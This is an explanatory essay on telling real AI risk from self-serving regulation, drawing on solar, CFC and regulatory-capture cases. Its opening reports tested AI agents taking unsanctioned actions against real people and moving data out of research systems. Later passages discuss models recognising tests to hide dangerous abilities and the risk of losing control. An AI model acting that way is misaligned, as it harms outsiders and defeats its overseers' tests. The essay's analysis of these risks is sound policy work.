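The AI Security Institute (AISI) then encountered similar behaviour by accident. On 28 July, during a routine hacking test, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by the AI agents it was testing. The disclosure embarrassed AISI, which is another reason to believe it.

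AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in normal use. But it shows that the behaviour can occur outside the developers' own tests. It also shows that testing can be hazardous, because an agent with internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas a faulty inverter on a laboratory bench could damage little beyond the bench.

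No tester has been able to check Amodei's forecast that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. AISI's simulations cover small networks, and nobody can safely run an experiment on the whole internet. Testers can measure whether agents are getting better at the steps such an attack would need, but they have to use judgement about how those steps would combine.

### What AI researchers expect

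The best-known evidence on dangers that nobody can test directly is a survey of researchers' opinions. Alexander cited this 2024 survey, in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip people of control over their future. Seventy-two per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

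The survey is useful because most of those who answered had no frontier model to sell. However, the result represents only the researchers who chose to answer, and in the team's previous survey, in 2023, about 15 per cent of those contacted did so. At that response rate, if half of the respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent but only a fifth of the non-respondents would have done so, the true share among everyone contacted would be about 25 per cent. People who worry about AI may be keener to respond, although those who find the subject silly may be equally keen.

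In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, also depending on the wording of the question. Other forecasts were unstable too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

An engineer can test a prediction of a voltage spike by opening the breaker, but nobody can check an opinion survey's answers about human extinction until it is too late to be useful. Researchers who give a 10 per cent chance of extinction have no record of past extinctions to learn from, and knowing how to build AI does not necessarily make them good at predicting its effects.

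Generalists with good forecasting records have been less worried than AI specialists. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and generalists gave 0.38 per cent. But the generalists also expected AI to take until about 2035 to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it reached that standard in 2025. Their record on other subjects is therefore a weak reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk.

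### The international report and the sceptics

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to a scientific consensus on these risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in reviewing the research, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. They concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The reviewers also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

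The report predates Mythos and the agents' attacks of that summer, so its account of current abilities is already somewhat out of date. It is also not fully independent of the testers, because AISI provides its secretariat.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That interest is a reason to discount his reassurance, just as Altman's and Amodei's interests are a reason to discount their warnings.

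Some sceptics have less to gain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and cautiously. They distinguish what a model can do from how much power it has, and they would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who may build AI. Their view depends heavily on people keeping AI out of critical systems until they have reason to trust it. AI agents that break into those systems are a problem for that argument, though the reported damage has been small so far.

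Some of the strongest evidence for concern comes from former employees, because leaving cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking $2 million in shares. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that his estimate is right. Employees who see nothing alarming tend to stay and attract no attention, so counting resignations overstates how worried employees are.

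Alexander concluded that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, but he gave no comparable survey of company staff. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that many experts would be worried even if no company had anything to gain.

### Who gives regulators evidence they can check

Lawmakers and agencies also receive evidence directly when they invite public comment on a proposed rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined which commenters back up their claims to US agencies about AI. The researchers feared "information capture", in which an industry gains control over decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match.

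The researchers collected 13,698 comments submitted in response to 40 requests for comment from 10 federal agencies. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, mostly notes from individuals, and kept 2,664. An AI model then extracted the sources cited in each comment, and the researchers checked a sample of its work against their own reading. The model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the type, and about four-fifths of those it reported were correct. The researchers then compared groups of commenters, allowing for the length of each comment.

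The table converts their main result into the number of sources expected in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | No reliable difference |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
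| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those sources were websites. Their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. In these comments, at least, companies did not overwhelm regulators with technical literature. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* had worried about companies controlling information. That could still happen in private meetings and testimony, which the study of these comments does not cover.

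Commenters of every kind cited their own work. Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent did so at least once, but 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, produced 55 per cent of all such citations. About 16 per cent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict the statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses were, however, more likely to cite their own work before peer review, in 64 per cent of cases against 38 per cent.

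The study counts citations without judging whether the source was sound or supported the claim. A company describing the results of its own tests might cite nothing, or only its own website, and still give the regulator true information that nobody else has. The business category also includes companies that are not frontier developers. The study is therefore better evidence about which claims a regulator can check than about which are right.

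### Dangers that can be measured and dangers that rest on forecasts

How much a developer's warning should count depends on what others can find out without it.

| Danger | What outsiders can measure | What still rests on forecasts | What the developer's warning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Success in simulated attacks | Whether defenders will keep up | Early notice about unreleased models |
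| Biological weapons | Whether people plan laboratory work better with a model's help | Whether anyone would complete an attack | Guidance on what to test |
| Agents acting without permission | Breaches and behaviour in tests | How damage will grow with ability | Records that only the company holds |
| Loss of control | Steps towards it, such as deception in tests | Whether those steps would combine into a catastrophe | An informed opinion from an interested party |

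Once a good test has been run, an incumbent's warning hardly affects a listener's estimate of the danger. In the earlier example, the warning raised that estimate from 20 to about 27 per cent. Suppose a test then detects the danger 95 per cent of the time when it is real and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it is not. After a positive result, the estimate is 88 per cent with the warning and 83 per cent without it. After a negative result, it is about 2 per cent with the warning and 1 per cent without it.

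That calculation fails if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. If the model hides the danger half the time, the test finds only about 48 per cent of real dangers, and a clean result lowers the listener's estimate only from 20 to about 12 per cent. An inverter cannot recognise a test in this way, so a reassuring result from an AI tester deserves less confidence than the same result from the solar tests, especially for deception and loss of control.

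Loss of control is also the danger that outside testers are least able to examine in advance. The systems that developers worry about most do not exist yet, and if AI begins to speed up AI research, the first signs will appear inside the companies. Developers may therefore know something that nobody else does, but they also choose which signs to publish. Outsiders cannot check a general warning. A warning is considerably more useful if it includes test records, a description of the failure and a date by which the developer expects it to get worse.

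The American tester is not set up to fill this gap. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the renamed centre will focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples. It does not mention loss of control, although recursive self-improvement was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty gives it a reason to find American models safe, the opposite of the incentive for a developer asking for new rules.

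## Which evidence separates real risk from protection

Outside testers can measure how well an AI model hacks, but not whether a future model would escape human control. Lawmakers who have to decide about dangers that nobody can test rely on indirect evidence, such as who else agrees with a warning and what the firm giving it has sacrificed. Probability theory has a short formula for how far each piece of evidence should move them:

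*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The prior odds are a listener's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

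Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm would gain so much from a safety rule that it would warn of a danger 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Its warning is then only about 1.06 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. A laboratory with no stake then tests the product. Its test catches a real danger 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, so a failed test is 19 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not.

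| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The firm's warning | 1.06 | 0.26 | 21% |
| The warning, and the product fails the test | 19 | 5.0 | 83% |
| The warning, and the product passes the test | 0.05 | 0.014 | 1% |

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If two separate groups each supply evidence with a ratio of 3, the estimate rises from 20 to 69 per cent, but it rises only to 43 per cent if the second group is repeating the first.

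A listener also needs to estimate separately how likely it is that the danger is real, that the rule reduces it, and that the firm steered the rule for its own benefit. Strong evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another. For example, the dispute over the ozone layer showed that a firm's expected profit from a rule is good evidence about its motives but almost none about chemistry.

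### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted restrictions for more than a decade. The United States phased out CFCs in most aerosols anyway, and American producers lost about 20 per cent of the global market as a result. The phase-out also left them with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for over ten years, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

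In September 1986 DuPont changed sides and supported an international limit on CFC emissions, while maintaining that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production.

DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, its own product. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were on sale. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete", so the market for them depended on government restrictions.

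In an example with invented figures, a company that sells 100 million kilograms of CFCs at $1 per kilogram and keeps 5 per cent as profit makes $5 million. If a ban on CFCs lets it sell 40 million kilograms of a substitute at $6 per kilogram and keep 15 per cent, it makes $36 million.

The hazard from CFCs was also real. In 1987 aircraft measurements over Antarctica provided strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole there. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The ozone layer's healing was documented 30 years later, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026).

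Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it was pursuing its economic interests, and that public alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of a stricter American law gave it the opportunity. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, argued in Grist (2011) that the company was responding to scientific evidence and had no workable substitutes at the time. DuPont had stopped its research on alternatives around 1980. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about them in 1986, the company repeated what it had said in 1979. The technical breakthroughs began in 1988.

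Parson also traced a popular story that DuPont had secretly solved the problem before the treaty to a 1993 journal article, which presented claims from interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, as fact. Maxwell co-wrote an article on the British response in the same journal that year, so Parson was probably criticising him. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 article claims only that DuPont had made limited progress on substitutes and trusted its ability to develop them. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) supports a version between the two. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the research in 1986, before governments signed the treaty.

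The timing suggests that profit was not DuPont's only reason for accepting limits on CFCs. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known about the substitutes for just as long, yet it opposed limits until 1986. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, CFC production was growing again and American regulation looked likely. That June, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Profit probably made limits easy for DuPont to accept, but these other changes explain the timing.

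DuPont gained less than it had hoped because electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, and Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. The Intercept (2018) reported that the same business, which DuPont had spun off as Chemours in 2015, was seeking help again and wanted the EPA to ensure a "level playing field" against makers of natural coolants. The Society of Environmental Journalists described the natural coolants as more environmentally friendly than the ones Chemours was selling. So the fact that DuPont was right about CFCs in 1986 is a poor reason to support Chemours's request in 2017.

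### Checks on the danger and the rule

An independent test is the strongest check because the firm making the safety claim has little control over the result. In Hawaii, tests showed that voltage spikes were real but smaller and shorter than engineers had estimated, and the utility more than doubled its limit on rooftop solar. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos could hack as well as the company said, but no such test exists for the risk of losing control of AI.

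A test can also be done too early to find the harm. In 1986 DuPont could cite measurements showing no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, and computer models predicting no significant change for several decades. Eighteen months later, a scientific panel reported ozone losses. A reassuring test of today's AI models is similarly weak evidence about next year's models.

Agreement from people with no stake is the next best evidence. California's consumer advocate came to agree with utilities that solar households were shifting costs onto others, and many academics with nothing to sell share the AI developers' fears, though experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. However, several experts may rely on the same few studies. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Furnas and colleagues, which found that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers used by congressional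 committees and think tanks were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides. A lawmaker who consults only one side's experts could therefore mistake agreement based on the same studies for independent confirmation.

How well a rule fits the hazard depends on its details. Hawaii's cap on rooftop solar addressed voltage spikes less well than the inverter standard that replaced it. A ban on Chinese AI models would not address misuse of American open-weight models, but requiring tests before release would.

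A good fit between a rule and the danger it addresses does not show that the danger exists, since a company could propose a well-designed rule against an imaginary hazard. A poor fit may only reflect hasty drafting. A rule can also remove one hazard and add another. HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in car air conditioning, does not destroy ozone but is a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide.

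### Checks on the firm

A firm that asks for a rule binding itself seems more credible than one that asks for a rule binding others. The utilities' caps and charges fell on customers who bought solar panels. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to restrict Chinese models would have burdened its competitors, while the tests and audits that Anthropic has proposed would apply to Anthropic itself. But a firm can also profit from a rule that binds it, as DuPont expected to do even though the treaty banned half of its main CFC output. It is therefore more useful to compare what a rule costs its advocate with what it costs the advocate's competitors.

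Companies sometimes give investors and regulators different explanations. The utilities' trade association published a study that treated rooftop solar mainly as a financial threat. Six months later, Arizona Public Service told its regulator that it was concerned with fairness, not its own lost revenue. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors that the rules it wanted could delay its products, which is consistent with its public statements.

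Securities law encourages companies to list even unlikely risks, so a filing that matches a company's public claims is not strong evidence of sincerity. A statement can also be accurate and still mislead. DuPont executive Dwight Bedsole testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week the company decided to stop making CFCs. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made the decision in 1986, when its managers understood the commercial consequences.

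The next check is whether the firm keeps its position when its interests change. Rocky Mountain Power accepted an exemption for plug-in solar kits in Utah and fought a similar one in Wyoming. OpenAI proposed licences for powerful AI models in 2023 and later dropped the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried about AI in 2013, before the company existed.

But a firm should also change its position when the evidence changes, so a reversal is strong evidence of self-interest only if the firm's interests changed and the evidence did not. On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace history of the company. DuPont announced that it would phase them out 20 days later, after the panel's report appeared.

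Firms sometimes make sacrifices voluntarily. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in its safety tests. The nearest equivalent in the solar disputes was Hawaiian Electric's decision to join tests that might have shown its limit to be unnecessary. Such a sacrifice may also be an investment. Falkner reports that DuPont spent more than $30 million on CFC substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which was good for the ozone layer but was also what it cost to enter a new market.

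The last check is whether the firm is open about whom it funds. Arizona Public Service secretly paid for advertisements against net metering and then denied it. The main donors to the AI industry's political committees are publicly known, and lobbyists in Washington have to register. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a report by the campaign group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. Whether the funding is open or hidden does not determine whether a claim is true.

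Payments for research matter as well as payments for advertisements. Hemmerich and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues, studied comments on US tobacco rules and found that opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not passed peer review.

The table applies the checks to three solar disputes, two AI disputes and the CFC case. The AI columns cover Anthropic's proposed rules for frontier developers and OpenAI's 2025 request concerning Chinese models.

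| Check | Hawaii's solar limit | Arizona's solar charge | Plug-in solar | Rules on frontier developers | Chinese AI models | CFC limits, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test agrees | Yes, but smaller danger | Yes, size disputed | Yes, for other hazards | For hacking only | For weak safeguards | Yes, by 1988 |
| People with no stake agree | Yes, on the hazard | Yes | Few, on line workers | Many, but not on the odds | Divided | Yes |
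| Remedy fits the hazard | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Fairly well | Poorly | Well |
| Rule binds its advocate | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same story to investors and regulators | Unknown | Doubtful | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Position survives a change in interests | Not tested | Not tested | No | Mostly | Not tested | No |
| Bears costs unasked | Joined the tests | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
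| Funding is open | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding up the favourable entries in a column would be a mistake, because the checks differ greatly in strength and some concern only the firm. DuPont does badly on two checks, but the danger was real and the treaty worked.

### What counts as proof of capture

Accusing a firm of regulatory capture requires different evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out three things that anyone who alleges it should show:

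- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive alone does not prove protection. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a murder case in which neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's death. The police would want to question the son, but a court could not convict him on the argument alone.

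They also reconsider a letter that the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised against trying to abolish the new federal railroad commission because he expected it to adopt "the business and railroad view of things". The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted the commission's capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the commission was captured from the start.

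The 2013 Arizona dispute does not meet the second part of the standard. The utility's deliberate action is well documented, but the regulator rejected both of its proposals and adopted a small charge instead.

California's SB 1047 is harder to judge. Companies lobbied openly against it, and the governor vetoed it. The veto was capture only if the bill would have served the public, and some legislators without a stake thought it was badly designed. Experts also disagree about what the public interest in AI is. The people interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

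If the veto of SB 1047 was capture, Carpenter and Moss would call it corrosive capture, in which firms make rules weaker than the public interest requires. They think firms unite more easily behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, than behind barriers that help some and hurt others. That fits the opposition to the bill, which included OpenAI, Google and Meta. They also describe pre-emption as a tool for weakening rules, citing federal bank regulators who used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to override state mortgage laws. A 2025 attempt to stop states enforcing their AI laws would have done something similar, but the Senate rejected it.

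An agency can quote a company without following its advice. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the old US airline regulator comes closest to meeting it, but that even there the proof is incomplete. They accept the risk of missing some real cases because they think false accusations are more common. Their standard is sensible for historians, who can wait for documents, but much less useful to a legislator voting on a bill, because the policy shift has not happened yet. Even proof of capture would not show that the danger was imaginary.

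### What share prices can and cannot show

Investors lose money if they misjudge who gains from a rule, so economists sometimes study how share prices react to it. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and treat any difference on the day of an announcement as the effect of the news:

*abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement*

If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises by 1 per cent, the share should rise by 1.2 per cent. If it rises by only 0.2 per cent on the day the government announces a rule, the abnormal return is −1 per cent. This method underestimates the effect of a rule that investors already expected. Suppose a rule will reduce a company's value by 10 per cent, and investors thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the government would adopt it. The shares would already have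 fallen by 7 per cent, so they would fall by only about 3 per cent more on the announcement.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether textile firms gained from a 1980 federal limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. Maloney and McCormick (1982) examined 14 textile firms' monthly returns over a year and found that their shares had done better than expected. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, used daily returns around 17 events. No single event had a reliable effect, but their best estimate was that cotton firms had lost about 23 per cent of their value across all 17. They found no advantage for the larger firms.

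*The Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) used company accounts instead. It found that the surviving firms were more efficient after 1981 and that smaller firms bore more of the cost. The rule may have pushed firms to buy better machines, which would support the idea that it favoured large ones. But the number of textile firms fell throughout the period as imports grew, and the survivors would probably have been more efficient anyway. None of these studies measured how many workers avoided lung disease, so they cannot show whether the rule was worthwhile.

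*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study published by the International Monetary Fund, found clearer winners from the European Union's AI Act. Around the time the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, companies that did a lot of business in the EU and were hiring AI staff quickly had higher stock returns. The researchers concluded that investors valued experience with European regulation, because neither company size nor lobbying explained the difference. Those companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there.

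The study is good evidence that investors expected the law to favour companies that already knew the regulators, which is how a rule can protect incumbents. It does not show that those companies had shaped the law, or that the dangers the law addressed were unreal. It also gives little direct evidence about frontier AI companies, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in 2021 and the law was proposed before the debate about frontier models.

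A small share-price reaction is also hard to interpret. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* found that the shares of 35 companies with affected power plants did not noticeably fall after President George H. W. Bush proposed new pollution limits in June 1989. Investors may have expected compliance to be cheap, or expected state commissions to let the utilities recover the cost from their customers.

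Counting new products measures barriers to entry more directly. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared AI healthcare devices in the EU before and after the AI Act was announced. It found no significant, sustained change in patents, medical device approvals or venture capital funding over six years, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. That is somewhat reassuring about the announcement's effect, but compliance burdens may only appear once regulators enforce the law.

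### Where the solar comparison fails

The solar disputes are a useful guide to how incumbents argue, but they differ from the AI disputes. A US utility is a regulated monopoly that loses sales to solar panels, so its interest in limiting them is easy to predict. AI developers compete with one another and have no guaranteed return. If a rule raises the price of their models, customers may switch to open-weight ones.

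Regulators can demand a utility's accounts, and the Arizona commission's staff used a utility's own figures to find problems with its case. Nobody has comparable authority over American AI developers, who mostly choose what to show outsiders. AI developers may have weaker reasons than utilities to exaggerate a danger, but their claims are harder to check.

Utilities warned about solar panels that other companies sold, whereas AI developers warn about their own products, and some of the rules they ask for would apply to themselves. This makes them more like DuPont in 1986 than Hawaiian Electric. But DuPont expected to sell a more profitable substitute, while AI developers would mostly keep selling the same kind of product under stricter conditions. Their warnings about Chinese models are much more like the utilities' warnings about solar.

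Engineers in Hawaii could test an inverter by disconnecting it repeatedly, and the worst outcome was a broken machine. Researchers cannot stage an AI catastrophe to learn how likely it is. AI test results also go out of date faster. Hawaii's dispute took about 17 months, from the utility's notice in September 2013 to the approvals of early 2015. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow about twelvefold in 17 months.

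The solar record also covers only a few disputes, and the best-documented ones involve risks that somebody could measure. Even if engineers found that utilities had exaggerated most of their warnings, that would not show that AI developers exaggerate as much about dangers nobody can measure.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

A lawmaker can make two mistakes, adopting a rule against a danger that is not real or failing to adopt one against a danger that is. These seldom cost the same. A rule is worth its cost if

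*chance that the danger is real × harm if it is real × share of the harm the rule prevents > cost of the rule*

The table uses invented figures. The break-even chance is the probability of danger above which the rule is worth its cost.

| Rule | Cost of the rule | Harm if the danger is real | Share of harm prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary limit on solar panels | $2 million | $10 million | 80% | 25% |
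| Tests before release of frontier models | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| Ban on one country's AI models | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | Over 100% |

If a warning from a firm with a stake in the outcome raised a listener's estimate of each danger from 20 to 27 per cent, only the decision on the solar limit would change. The tests are justified at either estimate. The ban would not be justified even if the danger were certain, because it would prevent too little of the harm. When the possible harm is very large, whether a firm's proposed rule would work matters more than the firm's motives.

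DuPont's 1986 statement used similar reasoning. The company thought scientists might need decades to resolve the uncertainties, and concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so waiting for proof would have meant adding gas that nobody could remove.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify a rule by naming a large enough disaster. If the harm in the table were $100 trillion, the tests would be worth their cost at a probability of 0.01 per cent. A firm that wants a rule has as much reason to exaggerate the harm as the probability, so outsiders should check both.

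A rule can also cost more than it seems to. Dickinson argues that early laws can lock in a technology's first designs and entrench incumbents, and that regulators are slow to update existing rules. If the tests cost $1 billion a year in compliance and lost competition, and lawmakers left them in place for 20 years, the break-even chance would rise from 1 to 20 per cent.

Companies that oppose a rule have an incentive to exaggerate its cost. In January 1990 DuPont testified that moving the end of CFC production up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions. The next year DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and the government moved the deadline to the end of 1995.

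Lawmakers can choose the policy that is easier to reverse if it proves wrong. Hawaii lifted its limit on rooftop solar within months of the tests. A developer can still release a model after testers delay it, but cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. However, a delay may also be irreversible for a start-up that runs out of money while waiting for approval.
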